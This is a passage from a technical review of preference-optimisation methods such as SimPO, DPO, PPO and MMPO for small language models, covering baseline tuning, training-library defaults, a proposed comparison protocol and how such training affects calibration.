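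Even smaller models can go through the full RLHF procedure. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained reward models and then ran PPO on five models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They used three collections of text with each model: simple children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia articles. They created the rejected answers by cutting off a good text halfway, shuffling its sentences or replacing it with a text that belonged to another prompt.

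PPO significantly raised the reward in 3 of the 15 combinations and significantly lowered it in one. The two clearest gains were on the children's stories, where Pythia-410M and SmolLM2-360M reached estimated win rates of about 60% against their SFT versions. These win rates are weak evidence of better writing. Haque and colleagues calculated them from the scores of the reward model used in training, so a policy that exploited the reward model's errors would also appear to win.

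Haque and colleagues argue that PPO helps only if the SFT model is already fluent and the reward model scores good text above bad. Their rule of thumb for fluency is a perplexity below 20, or an average log-probability above −3.0 nats per token. Every model whose reward rose by more than 0.2 met this condition. But three of the models that met it gained nothing on news articles, so fluency alone was not enough.

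Haque and colleagues describe technical faults that are useful to know when judging other studies, because a reinforcement learning baseline with one of these faults could make any offline loss look good. Some versions of TRL and its companion library for LoRA marked the LoRA weights as untrainable without warning. The policy generated answers and the program computed a loss, but the model never changed. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, a 16-bit number format produced probability ratios above a million within the first few steps. Haque and colleagues switched to 32-bit numbers, limited extreme rewards, skipped batches with large ratios and restored the last good weights after an invalid update.

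Haque and colleagues did not test DPO or SimPO, so their work can't show whether the added complexity of reinforcement learning is worthwhile. All their experiments together took about 16 GPU-hours on two workstation GPUs, which suggests that adding an offline baseline would have been feasible.

A result at about 3 billion parameters favours offline training. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) built a statistics specialist from Llama-3.2-3B, had Gemini, a larger model, write the preference pairs, and found that DPO gave better and more consistent results than GRPO. Li found the opposite at 1.5 billion parameters, where token-level GRPO clearly beat DPO. The two studies differ in subject matter, starting model and source of the pairs, and pairs from a much stronger model may give DPO information that a small policy could not discover through its own attempts.

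### SimPO as the default choice

Although this evidence is thin, Raheja and Pochhi confidently recommend SimPO in their 2026 survey for most people with moderate compute and reasonable preference data. They consider it the best compromise between simplicity, stability and performance. They reserve PPO for when the preference data cover too few kinds of answer or the model must go beyond them, and the budget allows four to eight times the cost of SFT. They put SimPO's cost at 1.2 times that of SFT and DPO's at 1.5 times.

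They argue partly from theory that length normalisation counters the tendency towards long answers, that the margin acts as a form of regularisation, and that a loss without a reference model can't inherit that model's errors. The experiments described so far support the first point best. The second is doubtful because large margins did damage in the tests by Meng and colleagues. They also recommend SimPO for people who need stability, which conflicts with its sensitivity to the learning rate.

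A table in the survey seems to supply the missing comparison with PPO. For Llama-3-8B, it lists length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 31.5% for SimPO, 28.4% for PPO and 25.1% for DPO. The origin of these numbers is unclear. The SimPO figure matches none of the results Meng and colleagues reported for that model. For PPO, the survey cites the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which appeared two years before Llama 3.

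The arithmetic scores have the same problem. According to the survey, SimPO raised Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score from 72.1% to 73.9%, but Meng and colleagues found drops of 15 and 18 points on the two versions of the model. The survey's SimPO scores for Gemma-2-9B match those in the original paper, but the survey lists no PPO result for that model.

The recommendation therefore has some support for chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where SimPO did well against other offline losses, but no traceable comparison with PPO supports it. Raheja and Pochhi make no separate recommendation for small models and list the effect of model size on preference learning as an open problem.

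## SimPO as a baseline for models from 135 million to 3 billion parameters

A baseline is an established method that researchers compare with a new one to see whether the new one is better. The comparison is fair only if they implement the baseline as its inventors described it and tune it about as much as the new method, because a poorly tuned baseline makes almost any new method look good.

SimPO is an appealing choice because it keeps only one model in memory, its loss takes a few lines of code, and Meng and colleagues reported high scores with it at 7 to 9 billion parameters. But the memory saving matters less for smaller models. A 16-bit reference model with 135 million parameters takes 0.27 gigabytes, a tiny share of a 48-gigabyte GPU. High scores at 7 billion parameters also don't show how SimPO behaves in a model fifty times smaller.

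### SimPO and DPO in the MMPO study

Najafi and Fyshe (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, used SimPO and DPO as baselines for their own method, MMPO. They trained SmolLM2-135M, SmolLM2-360M, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B. For the SmolLM2 models, they ran their own SFT on about 460,000 examples because the released chat versions had already gone through DPO. For Llama-3-8B, they started from the SFT model that Meng and colleagues had released.

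Najafi and Fyshe used 61,135 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and 12,359 from Orca DPO Pairs, both public datasets. Each run made five passes through the combined data in batches of 128, or about 2,900 updates. They trained all the weights of the SmolLM2 models and used LoRA for the Llama models.

The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions but compared each model with its own SFT version instead of GPT-4 Turbo. A score below 50% therefore means that preference training made the answers worse. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as judges, and each score is the average of their length-controlled win rates. The table shows the best win rate, in per cent, that each method reached at any β and after any pass, with the learning rates for the two baselines.

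| Model | MMPO | DPO | DPO learning rate | SimPO | SimPO learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 68.1 | 16.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 37 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SmolLM2-360M | 67.5 | 71.8 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 41 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.3 | 51.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | far below MMPO | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.4 | 64.5 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | below DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

SimPO never improved either SmolLM2 model. At 135 million parameters, its win rate peaked near 37% early in training and then fell to between 5% and 20%, depending on β. Najafi and Fyshe write that they could not reproduce SimPO's published lead over DPO and that DPO beat SimPO in all their experiments. The second statement is inconsistent with their results at 135 million parameters, where DPO's win rate peaked at 16.3%, below SimPO's peak.

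DPO's results tracked its learning rate more closely than model size. It did well at the two sizes where the search had selected a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ or less, and poorly at the two where it had selected 5 × 10⁻⁴. On Llama-3.2-1B with β = 0.01, DPO's win rate fell from 44.7% to 11.8% during training. SimPO's learning rate was at least 10⁻⁴ throughout the final comparison, so a high learning rate may explain its failures too.

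Najafi and Fyshe also averaged accuracy over ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. They concluded that MMPO preserves general abilities better than DPO, but their results are mixed. DPO's best average was higher than MMPO's by 0.04 points at 360 million parameters, 1.0 at 1 billion and 2.8 at 8 billion. At 135 million parameters, MMPO led by 34.4% to 33.1%, but guessing would score about 29%, so a model of this size has little measurable knowledge to lose.

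### MMPO's loss reduces to supervised fine-tuning

MMPO gives each answer a score

s = log π(y|x) + c,

where c depends on the reference model's log-probability, β and a margin, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within each batch. Nothing in c changes as the policy trains. The loss in the code that Najafi and Fyshe print is

L_MMPO = −log(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)) − log σ(s_w − s_l).

The first term comes from treating the two answers as samples of what the model might write. Its gradient makes both answers more likely, with a larger push for the higher-scoring one. The second term, which resembles DPO's loss, is meant to separate the two answers.

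The two terms almost cancel. Since σ(s_w − s_l) equals e^(s_w)/(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)), the second term can be rewritten as

−log σ(s_w − s_l) = log(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)) − s_w.

Adding the first term leaves

L_MMPO = −s_w = −log π(y_w|x) − c_w.

For example, with scores of −10 and −12, the first term is 9.87, the second is 0.13, and the loss is exactly 10. The constant c_w has no gradient, so minimising this loss is the same as SFT on the chosen answers. The rejected answers, the reference model and β have no effect on training.

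Najafi and Fyshe present MMPO's stability across values of β as one of its main advantages and attribute it largely to the rescaling within batches. If they ran the printed code, the stability follows from the algebra. In that case, removing the rescaling changes only c and should leave training unchanged. When they remove it, they report a lower peak accuracy and a slightly higher win rate on SmolLM2-360M, so these differences are a rough measure of noise.

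The study is still a useful comparison of SimPO and DPO with further SFT on the chosen answers. SFT beat both at 135 million and 1 billion parameters and came close to DPO at the other two sizes. Many of these answers came from models far stronger than SmolLM2, so a small model can gain a lot by imitating them. Li's arithmetic experiments gave a similar result at 1.5 billion parameters, where SFT beat every offline preference loss in the main comparison.

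### Which SimPO loss the baseline used

Najafi and Fyshe write SimPO's loss with summed log-probabilities, without dividing by length, and define the score for reward accuracy the same way. But they also say they used Hugging Face's TRL library for DPO and SimPO, and TRL's version of SimPO averages the log-probabilities over tokens. The same β leads to very different training depending on which loss they used.

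The table shows how much weight a pair of answers gets in the gradient when each answer is 200 tokens long. The first two versions use γ/β = 1.6, the ratio used for the SmolLM2 models.

| Loss | Chosen answer ahead by 0.5 nats per token | Ahead by 2 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged, β = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Averaged, β = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Summed, β = 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Summed, β = 0.5 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
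| Meng and colleagues, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The code is not a fair stand-in for the published method, whether it averaged or summed the token log-probabilities. If it averaged them, the loss hardly ever stopped pushing the two answers apart, and only the learning rate and the length of training limited the damage. If it summed them, the gradient weights at β = 0.01 shrank at a reasonable rate, but the loss had the length bias that SimPO was designed to remove.

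TRL can also add an imitation term to SimPO, but Najafi and Fyshe probably switched it off. With averaging and β = 0.01, giving this term a weight of 1 would make it about 200 times as strong as the preference term. Training would have been nearly the same as SFT on the chosen answers, and SimPO's results should have resembled MMPO's.

Najafi and Fyshe's method of choosing settings made matters worse. Their appendix describes trying six learning rates for up to two passes, then four values of β, then six values of γ/β, and keeping whatever gave the highest reward accuracy on held-out pairs. In earlier experiments, reward accuracy kept rising while the model's writing deteriorated, so this criterion can favour settings that train the model too aggressively. The lowest learning rate they tried, 10⁻⁶, was also already too high for SimPO on Pythia 1B.

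Najafi and Fyshe suggest that SimPO's advantage may not carry over to models with limited capacity or to LoRA. Limited capacity alone is an unlikely explanation, because SimPO also lost to DPO in their 8-billion-parameter run. That run started from the same SFT model on which Meng and colleagues had found SimPO ahead of DPO by 22.0% to 18.2%, and most of its data came from the same dataset. The main differences were its settings, its use of LoRA and its longer training.

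### Settings in other studies of small models

Other studies of small models also ran SimPO far from its recommended settings, as the table shows.

| Study | Parameters | β | γ/β | Learning rate | Weights trained | Choice of SimPO settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | 2 to 10 | 0.12 to 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | all | separate search for each model |
| Najafi and Fyshe | 135 and 360 million | 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 | 1.6 | 10⁻⁴ | all | search by reward accuracy |
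| Najafi and Fyshe | 1 billion | 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 | 1.0 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | LoRA | search by reward accuracy |
| Li | 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion | 0.1 | 5 | 10⁻⁶ | all | fixed values |
| Afanasyev and Iov | 3 billion | not given | γ = 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | LoRA | same learning rate for all losses |

In every small-model row that lists a β, the value is at most a quarter of the smallest one Meng and colleagues settled on. SimPO did badly in all three studies of small models. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned their losses more carefully, and in their comparison SimPO trailed DPO by only 0.8 points on Llama-3.2-3B. This pattern suggests that tuning explains much of SimPO's poor record in small models, although the studies also differ in their data and tests.

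Baselines can also go wrong through their labels. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. They call their preference loss DPO, but the formula they print has no reference model:

L = −log σ(β · (log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x))).

The answer here is a single label, so its summed and average log-probabilities are equal. If the code matches the formula, the result reported as "DPO" is for SimPO with γ = 0.

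In this task, the loss is also close to ordinary SFT because there are only two labels, whose probabilities add up to 1. If d is the difference between their log-probabilities, the correct label has a probability of σ(d). The SFT loss is therefore −log σ(d), while the preference loss is −log σ(βd). Feng and Yang used β = 0.2, which mainly makes the push toward the correct label fade more slowly as d grows. At d = 5, where the correct label already has a probability of 99.3%, the weight is 0.007 under SFT and 0.27 under the preference loss.

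The accuracies were therefore almost the same: 89.87% for SFT alone, 89.46% for the preference loss alone, and 90.05% for SFT followed by the preference loss. Each result comes from a single run, evaluated on 40,430 development examples that Feng and Yang also used to select the best checkpoint. The sampling error is about 0.15 points. Other choices mattered far more. Increasing the training data from 2,830 to 283,000 examples raised accuracy from 78.7% to 88.7%, and after three passes of SFT, full training beat the best LoRA setting by 2.9 points.

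Feng and Yang also tried preference training on Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen answers and GPT-2's continuations as the rejected ones. Training on 97 pairs raised chrF, which measures overlap in short strings of characters, by 0.19 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.28 between repeated samples from the SFT model. Training on 325 pairs, made from five rejected continuations for each of 65 prompts, gave no gain, so extra pairs from the same prompts did not make up for the shortage of prompts.

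### SimPO in training libraries

Much of the variation in SimPO baselines probably starts with software defaults. Hugging Face's TRL library includes the SimPO loss in its CPO trainer, whose introductory example trains a model with 0.5 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. With TRL's default β and γ, the preference term's gradient has a weight of β · σ(γ), or 0.06, when the two answers have equal average log-probabilities, while the default imitation (SFT) term has a weight of 1. A user who changes only the name of the loss therefore gets a "SimPO" model trained mostly by SFT. TRL 0.25 also defaults to a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and three passes through the data.

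Li used the same β, γ, learning rate and number of passes in a separate framework. Defaults can spread between codebases this way and be mistaken for the published method.

Swift, another training library, has defaults much closer to the original. Its *RLHF* documentation lists β = 2 and γ = 1, which set a target gap of 0.5 nats per token. But Swift also adds an imitation term with a weight of 1, which users must set to zero to get the original method. PyTorch's torchtune version is adapted from TRL's code and has no setting for an imitation term.

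SimPO's status in TRL has also changed. In mid-2026, Hugging Face's *TRL* overview marked the CPO trainer as experimental, but not the DPO trainer. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* announcement explains that version numbers signal incompatible changes only in the stable part of the library, while experimental methods can change at any time. A paper that uses SimPO as a baseline should therefore state the library version and settings.

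Hugging Face's collection of published recipes also includes a method that adds SFT to DPO with a weight of 0.005, 200 times smaller than the default SFT weight for SimPO, so an imitation term need not dominate. A small weight might keep a small model's likelihoods from falling without turning preference training into SFT, but it would be one more setting to tune.

### How developers trained released models

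Developers of released models have often used methods other than SimPO. Najafi and Fyshe note that the chat versions of SmolLM2 were trained with DPO. The Tulu 3 team chose length-normalised DPO over SimPO.

DeepSeek made the smaller models it released alongside DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, by training Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's solutions. According to Hugging Face's summary, this worked better for small models than reinforcement learning from scratch. MMPO's loss also amounts to imitation when the chosen answers come from stronger models. If a SimPO baseline doesn't beat such imitation, there is little reason to use rejected answers.

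### A fair protocol

A fair comparison starts every method from the same SFT model and uses the same prompts and preference pairs. It should include SimPO, DPO and further SFT on the chosen answers. Without the SFT run, nobody can tell whether a gain comes from learning preferences or from training on better text. Length-normalised DPO is also useful because it shows whether an advantage of SimPO comes from averaging log-probabilities over length or from dropping the reference model.

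The source of the pairs affects how strong the SFT run will be. If stronger models wrote the chosen answers, SFT can teach the starting model skills it lacks. If the starting model wrote both answers, SFT can only move it toward its own best answers, so the comparison mainly shows what the preference loss adds. Meng and colleagues built the pairs for their Instruct setting this second way, sampling at a temperature of 0.8. A very small model may produce only bad answers, so it helps to check that their scores differ clearly before training.

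Each method should get the same number of search runs, with settings chosen by win rate on held-out prompts. For example, a team training a 360-million-parameter model, with one pass through 60,000 pairs per preference run, might have a budget of 12 search runs for each method.

| | SimPO | DPO | SFT on chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rates | 2 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | the same four | four, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ |
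| Other settings | β = 2 or 10; γ/β = 0.2 or 0.5 | β = 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 | one, two or three passes |
| First stage | 4 runs at β = 2, γ/β = 0.5 | 4 runs at β = 0.05 | all 12 combinations |
| Second stage | 3 other settings at the 2 best rates: 6 runs | 3 other settings at the 2 best rates: 6 runs | – |
| In reserve | 2 runs | 2 runs | – |

The learning rates cover a wide range because the rates that have worked vary widely. SimPO needed about 2 × 10⁻⁷ on Pythia 1B, while DPO did well at 5 × 10⁻⁵ on SmolLM2-360M. The reserve runs extend the range if the best value is at its edge. With LoRA, all the rates should be higher, perhaps by a factor of ten. The SFT runs make 24 passes in total, but each pass processes only the chosen answers, so they take about as much compute as 12 passes over pairs.

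Equal numbers of runs matter because picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. A win rate on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If 12 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would overstate the true win rate by about 5.8 points. With four settings, it would overstate it by about 3.6 points, so a method tested with 12 settings would gain about 2 points by luck over a method tested with four.

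To remove this inflation, the team should discard the search scores and retrain the best setting of each method with five new random seeds. Li's three corrected SimPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters had a standard deviation of about 2 points on GSM8K. With similar variation, five seeds per method would be enough to reliably detect only differences of roughly 3 points or more. The seeds must also change the order of the data, which they did not do in Li's original runs.

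The comparison takes 36 search runs and 15 final runs. One SimPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model took Meng and colleagues 8 H100-hours. If time scales with model size, a run at 360 million parameters should take about 0.36 hours, and all 51 runs about 18 hours. Small models use a GPU less efficiently and DPO takes somewhat longer, so 50 hours is a safer estimate, or $150 at Li's price of $3 per hour. Scoring 200 prompts for each search run and 805 for each final run adds about 19,000 comparisons by the judge model, or twice as many if it judges each pair in both orders.

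For the final runs, the starting model is a better opponent than GPT-4 Turbo, which would beat a very small model almost every time. The results should include the raw and length-controlled win rates, the average answer length and the share of repetitive answers. Tests of retained abilities are informative only where the starting model scores well above chance. For a model with 135 million parameters, this may exclude GSM8K and MMLU and leave only easier tests such as PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks.

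## Calibration after SimPO and related training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Good calibration helps people judge which answers to trust. The SimPO and DPO losses both train a model to separate the answers that labellers preferred from the ones they rejected, and neither loss contains a term for calibration.

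### Three meanings of calibration

Most studies measure a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to its answers. In a multiple-choice test, they take the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token and divide each by the sum of all four. If the model gives A a probability of 0.30 and the other three letters a combined 0.10, its confidence in A is 0.75.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence in free-text answers as e^ℓ, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, where ℓ is again the average log-probability. SimPO's reward is β · ℓ, so SimPO trains this measure of confidence directly. The measure also depends on the answer's length. When a model names a person or place, most of the uncertainty lies in the first token. If that token has a probability of 0.60 and the others are nearly certain, a one-token name gets a confidence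 of 0.60 and a four-token name gets 0.88. Some apparent overconfidence may therefore come from the averaging.

A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by ending an answer with a score from 0 to 10. The score is part of the generated text, so it may not match the token probabilities.

For the preference loss, calibration instead concerns the Bradley-Terry probability that labellers prefer one answer to the other. This probability is well calibrated if, for example, labellers choose answer A in 60% of the cases where the formula gives 0.60. It does not measure whether A is true.

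### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten, and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers that fall into two groups.

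| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.19. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups, so the ECE equals the average confidence minus the overall accuracy, 0.79 − 0.60. In an overconfident model, the ECE can therefore rise either because confidence goes up or because accuracy goes down.

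The Brier score averages the squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the score is 0.28, and almost two thirds of it comes from the two wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95.

A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. If the model gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.60, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would improve to 0.24, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell correct answers from wrong ones. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.58 in the original example, but it would be 0.50, the same as for guessing, if every answer had the same confidence.

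ECE also overstates miscalibration in small samples. With 200 questions in ten equal groups, a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of around 0.08, because the accuracy of 20 answers varies so much by chance. With 22,000 questions, its ECE would fall below 0.01.

### How the margin distorts the preference probability

Suppose many labellers compare the same two answers and a fraction p of them prefer A. Let Δ be A's reward minus B's. The average SimPO loss for this pair is

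−p · log σ(Δ − γ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ − γ).

Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives the best gap:

p · σ(γ − Δ) = (1 − p) · σ(γ + Δ).

Without a margin, the solution is σ(Δ) = p, the labellers' true split. With p = 0.6 and γ = 1, Δ is 0.73 and σ(Δ) is 0.68. Anyone who reads the reward gap as a Bradley-Terry probability would conclude that 68% of labellers prefer A, when only 60% do. The table gives the implied probability for several margins. Meng and colleagues used margins of 1.6 for Mistral-7B Base and 3 for Llama-3-8B Instruct with the new labels.

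| Labellers who prefer A | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.6 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The margin always exaggerates the majority's view, and a larger margin exaggerates it more. At γ = 3, 60% becomes 91%. The size of the distortion depends on γ, not β, which only determines how many nats per token produce a given reward gap. The distortion can be reversed by solving the same equation for p, which gives σ(γ + Δ)/(σ(γ + Δ) + σ(γ − Δ)). At γ = 1, this formula turns a reward gap of 0.73 back into 0.60.

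This correction works only if training has reached the best gap, but most datasets have no finite best gap. UltraFeedback has one label per pair, so p is 1 for whichever answer that label favours. The equation then requires σ(γ − Δ) to be zero, which no finite Δ achieves. The same is true of DPO and of SimPO without a margin. In practice, the gap stays finite because the pair's weight shrinks, training ends, or similar pairs have opposite labels. On the training pairs, the implied probability therefore depends partly on how long and how fast the model trained.

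### Why this does not settle calibration on facts

The distortion and the missing optimum don't predict how confident a model will be about facts. SimPO's loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so it can be the same whether the model's confidence in both is high or low. The training pairs are also mostly long chat answers, while factual tests ask for a name or a letter, so training changes the tested probabilities only indirectly.

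A policy can have perfectly calibrated preference probabilities and still assign extreme probabilities to answers. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive this for RLHF and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and 80% of labellers prefer A. The optimal policy then makes A (0.8/0.2)^(1/β) times as probable as B. With β = 0.1, this ratio is about a million, so the policy generates A 99.9999% of the time. DPO's implicit rewards still give the correct preference probability, 0.80.

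The same calculation for SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1 gives an optimal gap of 1.08 nats per token. If A and B are single tokens, A is 2.9 times as probable as B and gets 75% of their combined probability. At 13 tokens each, the ratio reaches about a million, as with DPO, and at 200 tokens the total gap is 215 nats. In theory, SimPO should distort the choice between one-word answers much less than DPO does, and the choice between long answers much more. Real training with one label per pair does not necessarily stop at either optimum.

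Meng and colleagues suspected that choosing γ involves a trade-off between fitting the true rewards more closely and keeping "a well-calibrated likelihood", but they didn't compare confidence with accuracy. In their experiment, larger margins made the chosen answers less probable, which would suggest too little confidence in good answers, whereas the studies of factual questions mostly report too much confidence in wrong ones. SimPO's higher TruthfulQA scores don't show whether calibration improved, because they measure how often the model chose correctly, regardless of its confidence.

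### A direct measurement of SimPO

Huang and colleagues measured the effect on the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, training a separate copy with each loss for one pass through 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The resulting models answered 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, two collections of short factual questions. "Confident errors" in the table are wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Bounded DPO is the team's own method, which limits how far the loss widens the gap.

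| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Confident errors | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8% | 0.357 | 1,615 | 0.835 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 45.4% | 0.390 | 1,687 | 0.844 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 47.1% | 0.378 | 1,641 | 0.849 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 46.8% | 0.389 | 1,701 | 0.857 |
| Bounded DPO | 47.7% | 0.361 | 1,580 | 0.838 |

SimPO had the highest ECE and the lowest accuracy, although DPO with β = 0.05 came within 0.001 of its ECE and made more confident errors. The starting model had an ECE of 0.357, so most of the miscalibration was there before any of this training.

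The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals average confidence if a model is overconfident in every group. By this estimate, SimPO raised confidence by only 0.009 while accuracy fell by 0.024, so about three quarters of the rise in ECE came from lost accuracy. With DPO at β = 0.1, two thirds of the rise came from higher confidence.

Measurements at the first token of the answer show the same pattern. The top token's lead over the runner-up, measured in logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities), grew from 3.61 to 3.80 with SimPO and to 3.92 with DPO. The entropy of the first token rose slightly with SimPO, from 0.91 to 0.99, and fell to 0.80 with DPO. These results suggest that DPO made the model concentrate more probability on its top choice, while SimPO made more of its choices wrong. Huang and colleagues instead conclude that SimPO causes the most severe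 overconfidence because it has no reference model to anchor it.

The accuracy loss may also depend on the settings. Huang and colleagues ran SimPO with one value of γ, but they tried nine combinations of the two settings for bounded DPO, the method they wanted to test. They don't give SimPO's β, though they say that all methods were trained under identical conditions. If those conditions included the learning rate they list for DPO, 5 × 10⁻⁶, SimPO ran at ten times the rate Meng and colleagues chose for an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. If SimPO also used DPO's β of 0.1, its target gap was 10 nats per token.

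Some of the paper's figures conflict. For DPO with β = 0.1 after one pass, one table gives an ECE of 0.377 and another gives 0.282, though both list 1,630 confident errors. In the main comparison, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% for the pre-trained version to 41.6% for the instruction-tuned version, but a breakdown by dataset shows it rising on both PopQA and TriviaQA. Differences within one table are safer to use than the absolute values.

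### Confidence after DPO and reinforcement learning

*The Alignment Paradox* also makes a larger claim about post-training as a whole. Huang and colleagues compared pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The ECE ranged from 0.017 to 0.097 before instruction tuning and from 0.262 to 0.400 after it, and confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold.

The Tulu 3 developers released a checkpoint after each training stage, which helps separate the effects of the stages. Training made the model confident about more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so the share of confident answers that are wrong is more informative than the number of confident errors. The percentages below are calculated from Huang and colleagues' counts for the 8-billion-parameter model.

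| Stage | Answers with confidence of at least 0.95 | Share of these that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| SFT | 14.4% | 8.0% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 28.4% | 13.5% |

In a well-calibrated model, at most 5% of these answers would be wrong. Every training stage moved the model further from that standard, and SFT moved it about as far as DPO did. Tulu 3 used length-normalised DPO, which is closer to SimPO than ordinary DPO is.

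Calibration also depends on the prompt format. In Huang and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B made 637 confident errors with the chat format and 108 without it, compared with 18 for the pre-trained version. Removing the format therefore eliminated about 85% of the increase. It eliminated about two thirds for Qwen3-8B and about half for Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the increase to changes in the models' weights, because instruction-tuned models still made more confident errors than pre-trained ones without the chat format, but their counts suggest otherwise for the first two models. A calibration result for a SimPO model therefore applies only to the prompt format that produced it.

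Repeated sampling does not reliably reveal these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, 68% of the errors came back unchanged.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) found ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20 on multiple-choice questions for four preference-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They suggest that a model trained to strongly favour one answer of a pair also learns to strongly favour one option letter, whether or not it is correct. The team deliberately chose models with poor calibration and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B chat model, which was reasonably well calibrated, so these four models don't represent preference training in general.

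In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B with SFT, GRPO and DPO for 1,600 steps each, using the same data from seven tasks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence from the probabilities of the labels. For arithmetic and open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

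| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE fell after SFT, GRPO and DPO, although Xie and colleagues say that SFT made confidence more reliable and the other two made it less reliable. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so its calibration had room to improve. For GRPO, the 2.4-point gain in accuracy could explain most of the 2.8-point fall in ECE. For DPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6, so accuracy explains less of the change. Only DPO's lower AUROC supports the claim that these two methods made confidence less reliable.

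SFT did best because its loss trains calibration directly, without involving human preferences. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so if 70% of a set of indistinguishable questions have the answer "Yes", it is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70. The training data also included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so SFT trained the model on the same skill the test measured.

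The improvement was large enough to matter in practice. Xie and colleagues let each model look up documents whenever its confidence in a TriviaQA answer fell below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions for which the starting model looked up documents rose only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. The SFT model's share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from always looking them up.

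The smallest model these studies trained and tested for calibration is Qwen3-4B, which is above this report's size limit for small language models. Multiple-choice calibration would also be of little use for the very smallest models. If a model is right on about 25% of four-option questions, good calibration requires a confidence near 25% on almost every answer, so the confidence scores wouldn't help anyone choose between answers.

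### Confidence stated in words

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied the confidence scores that models state for their own answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, SFT models gave a fairly wide range of scores, while versions trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

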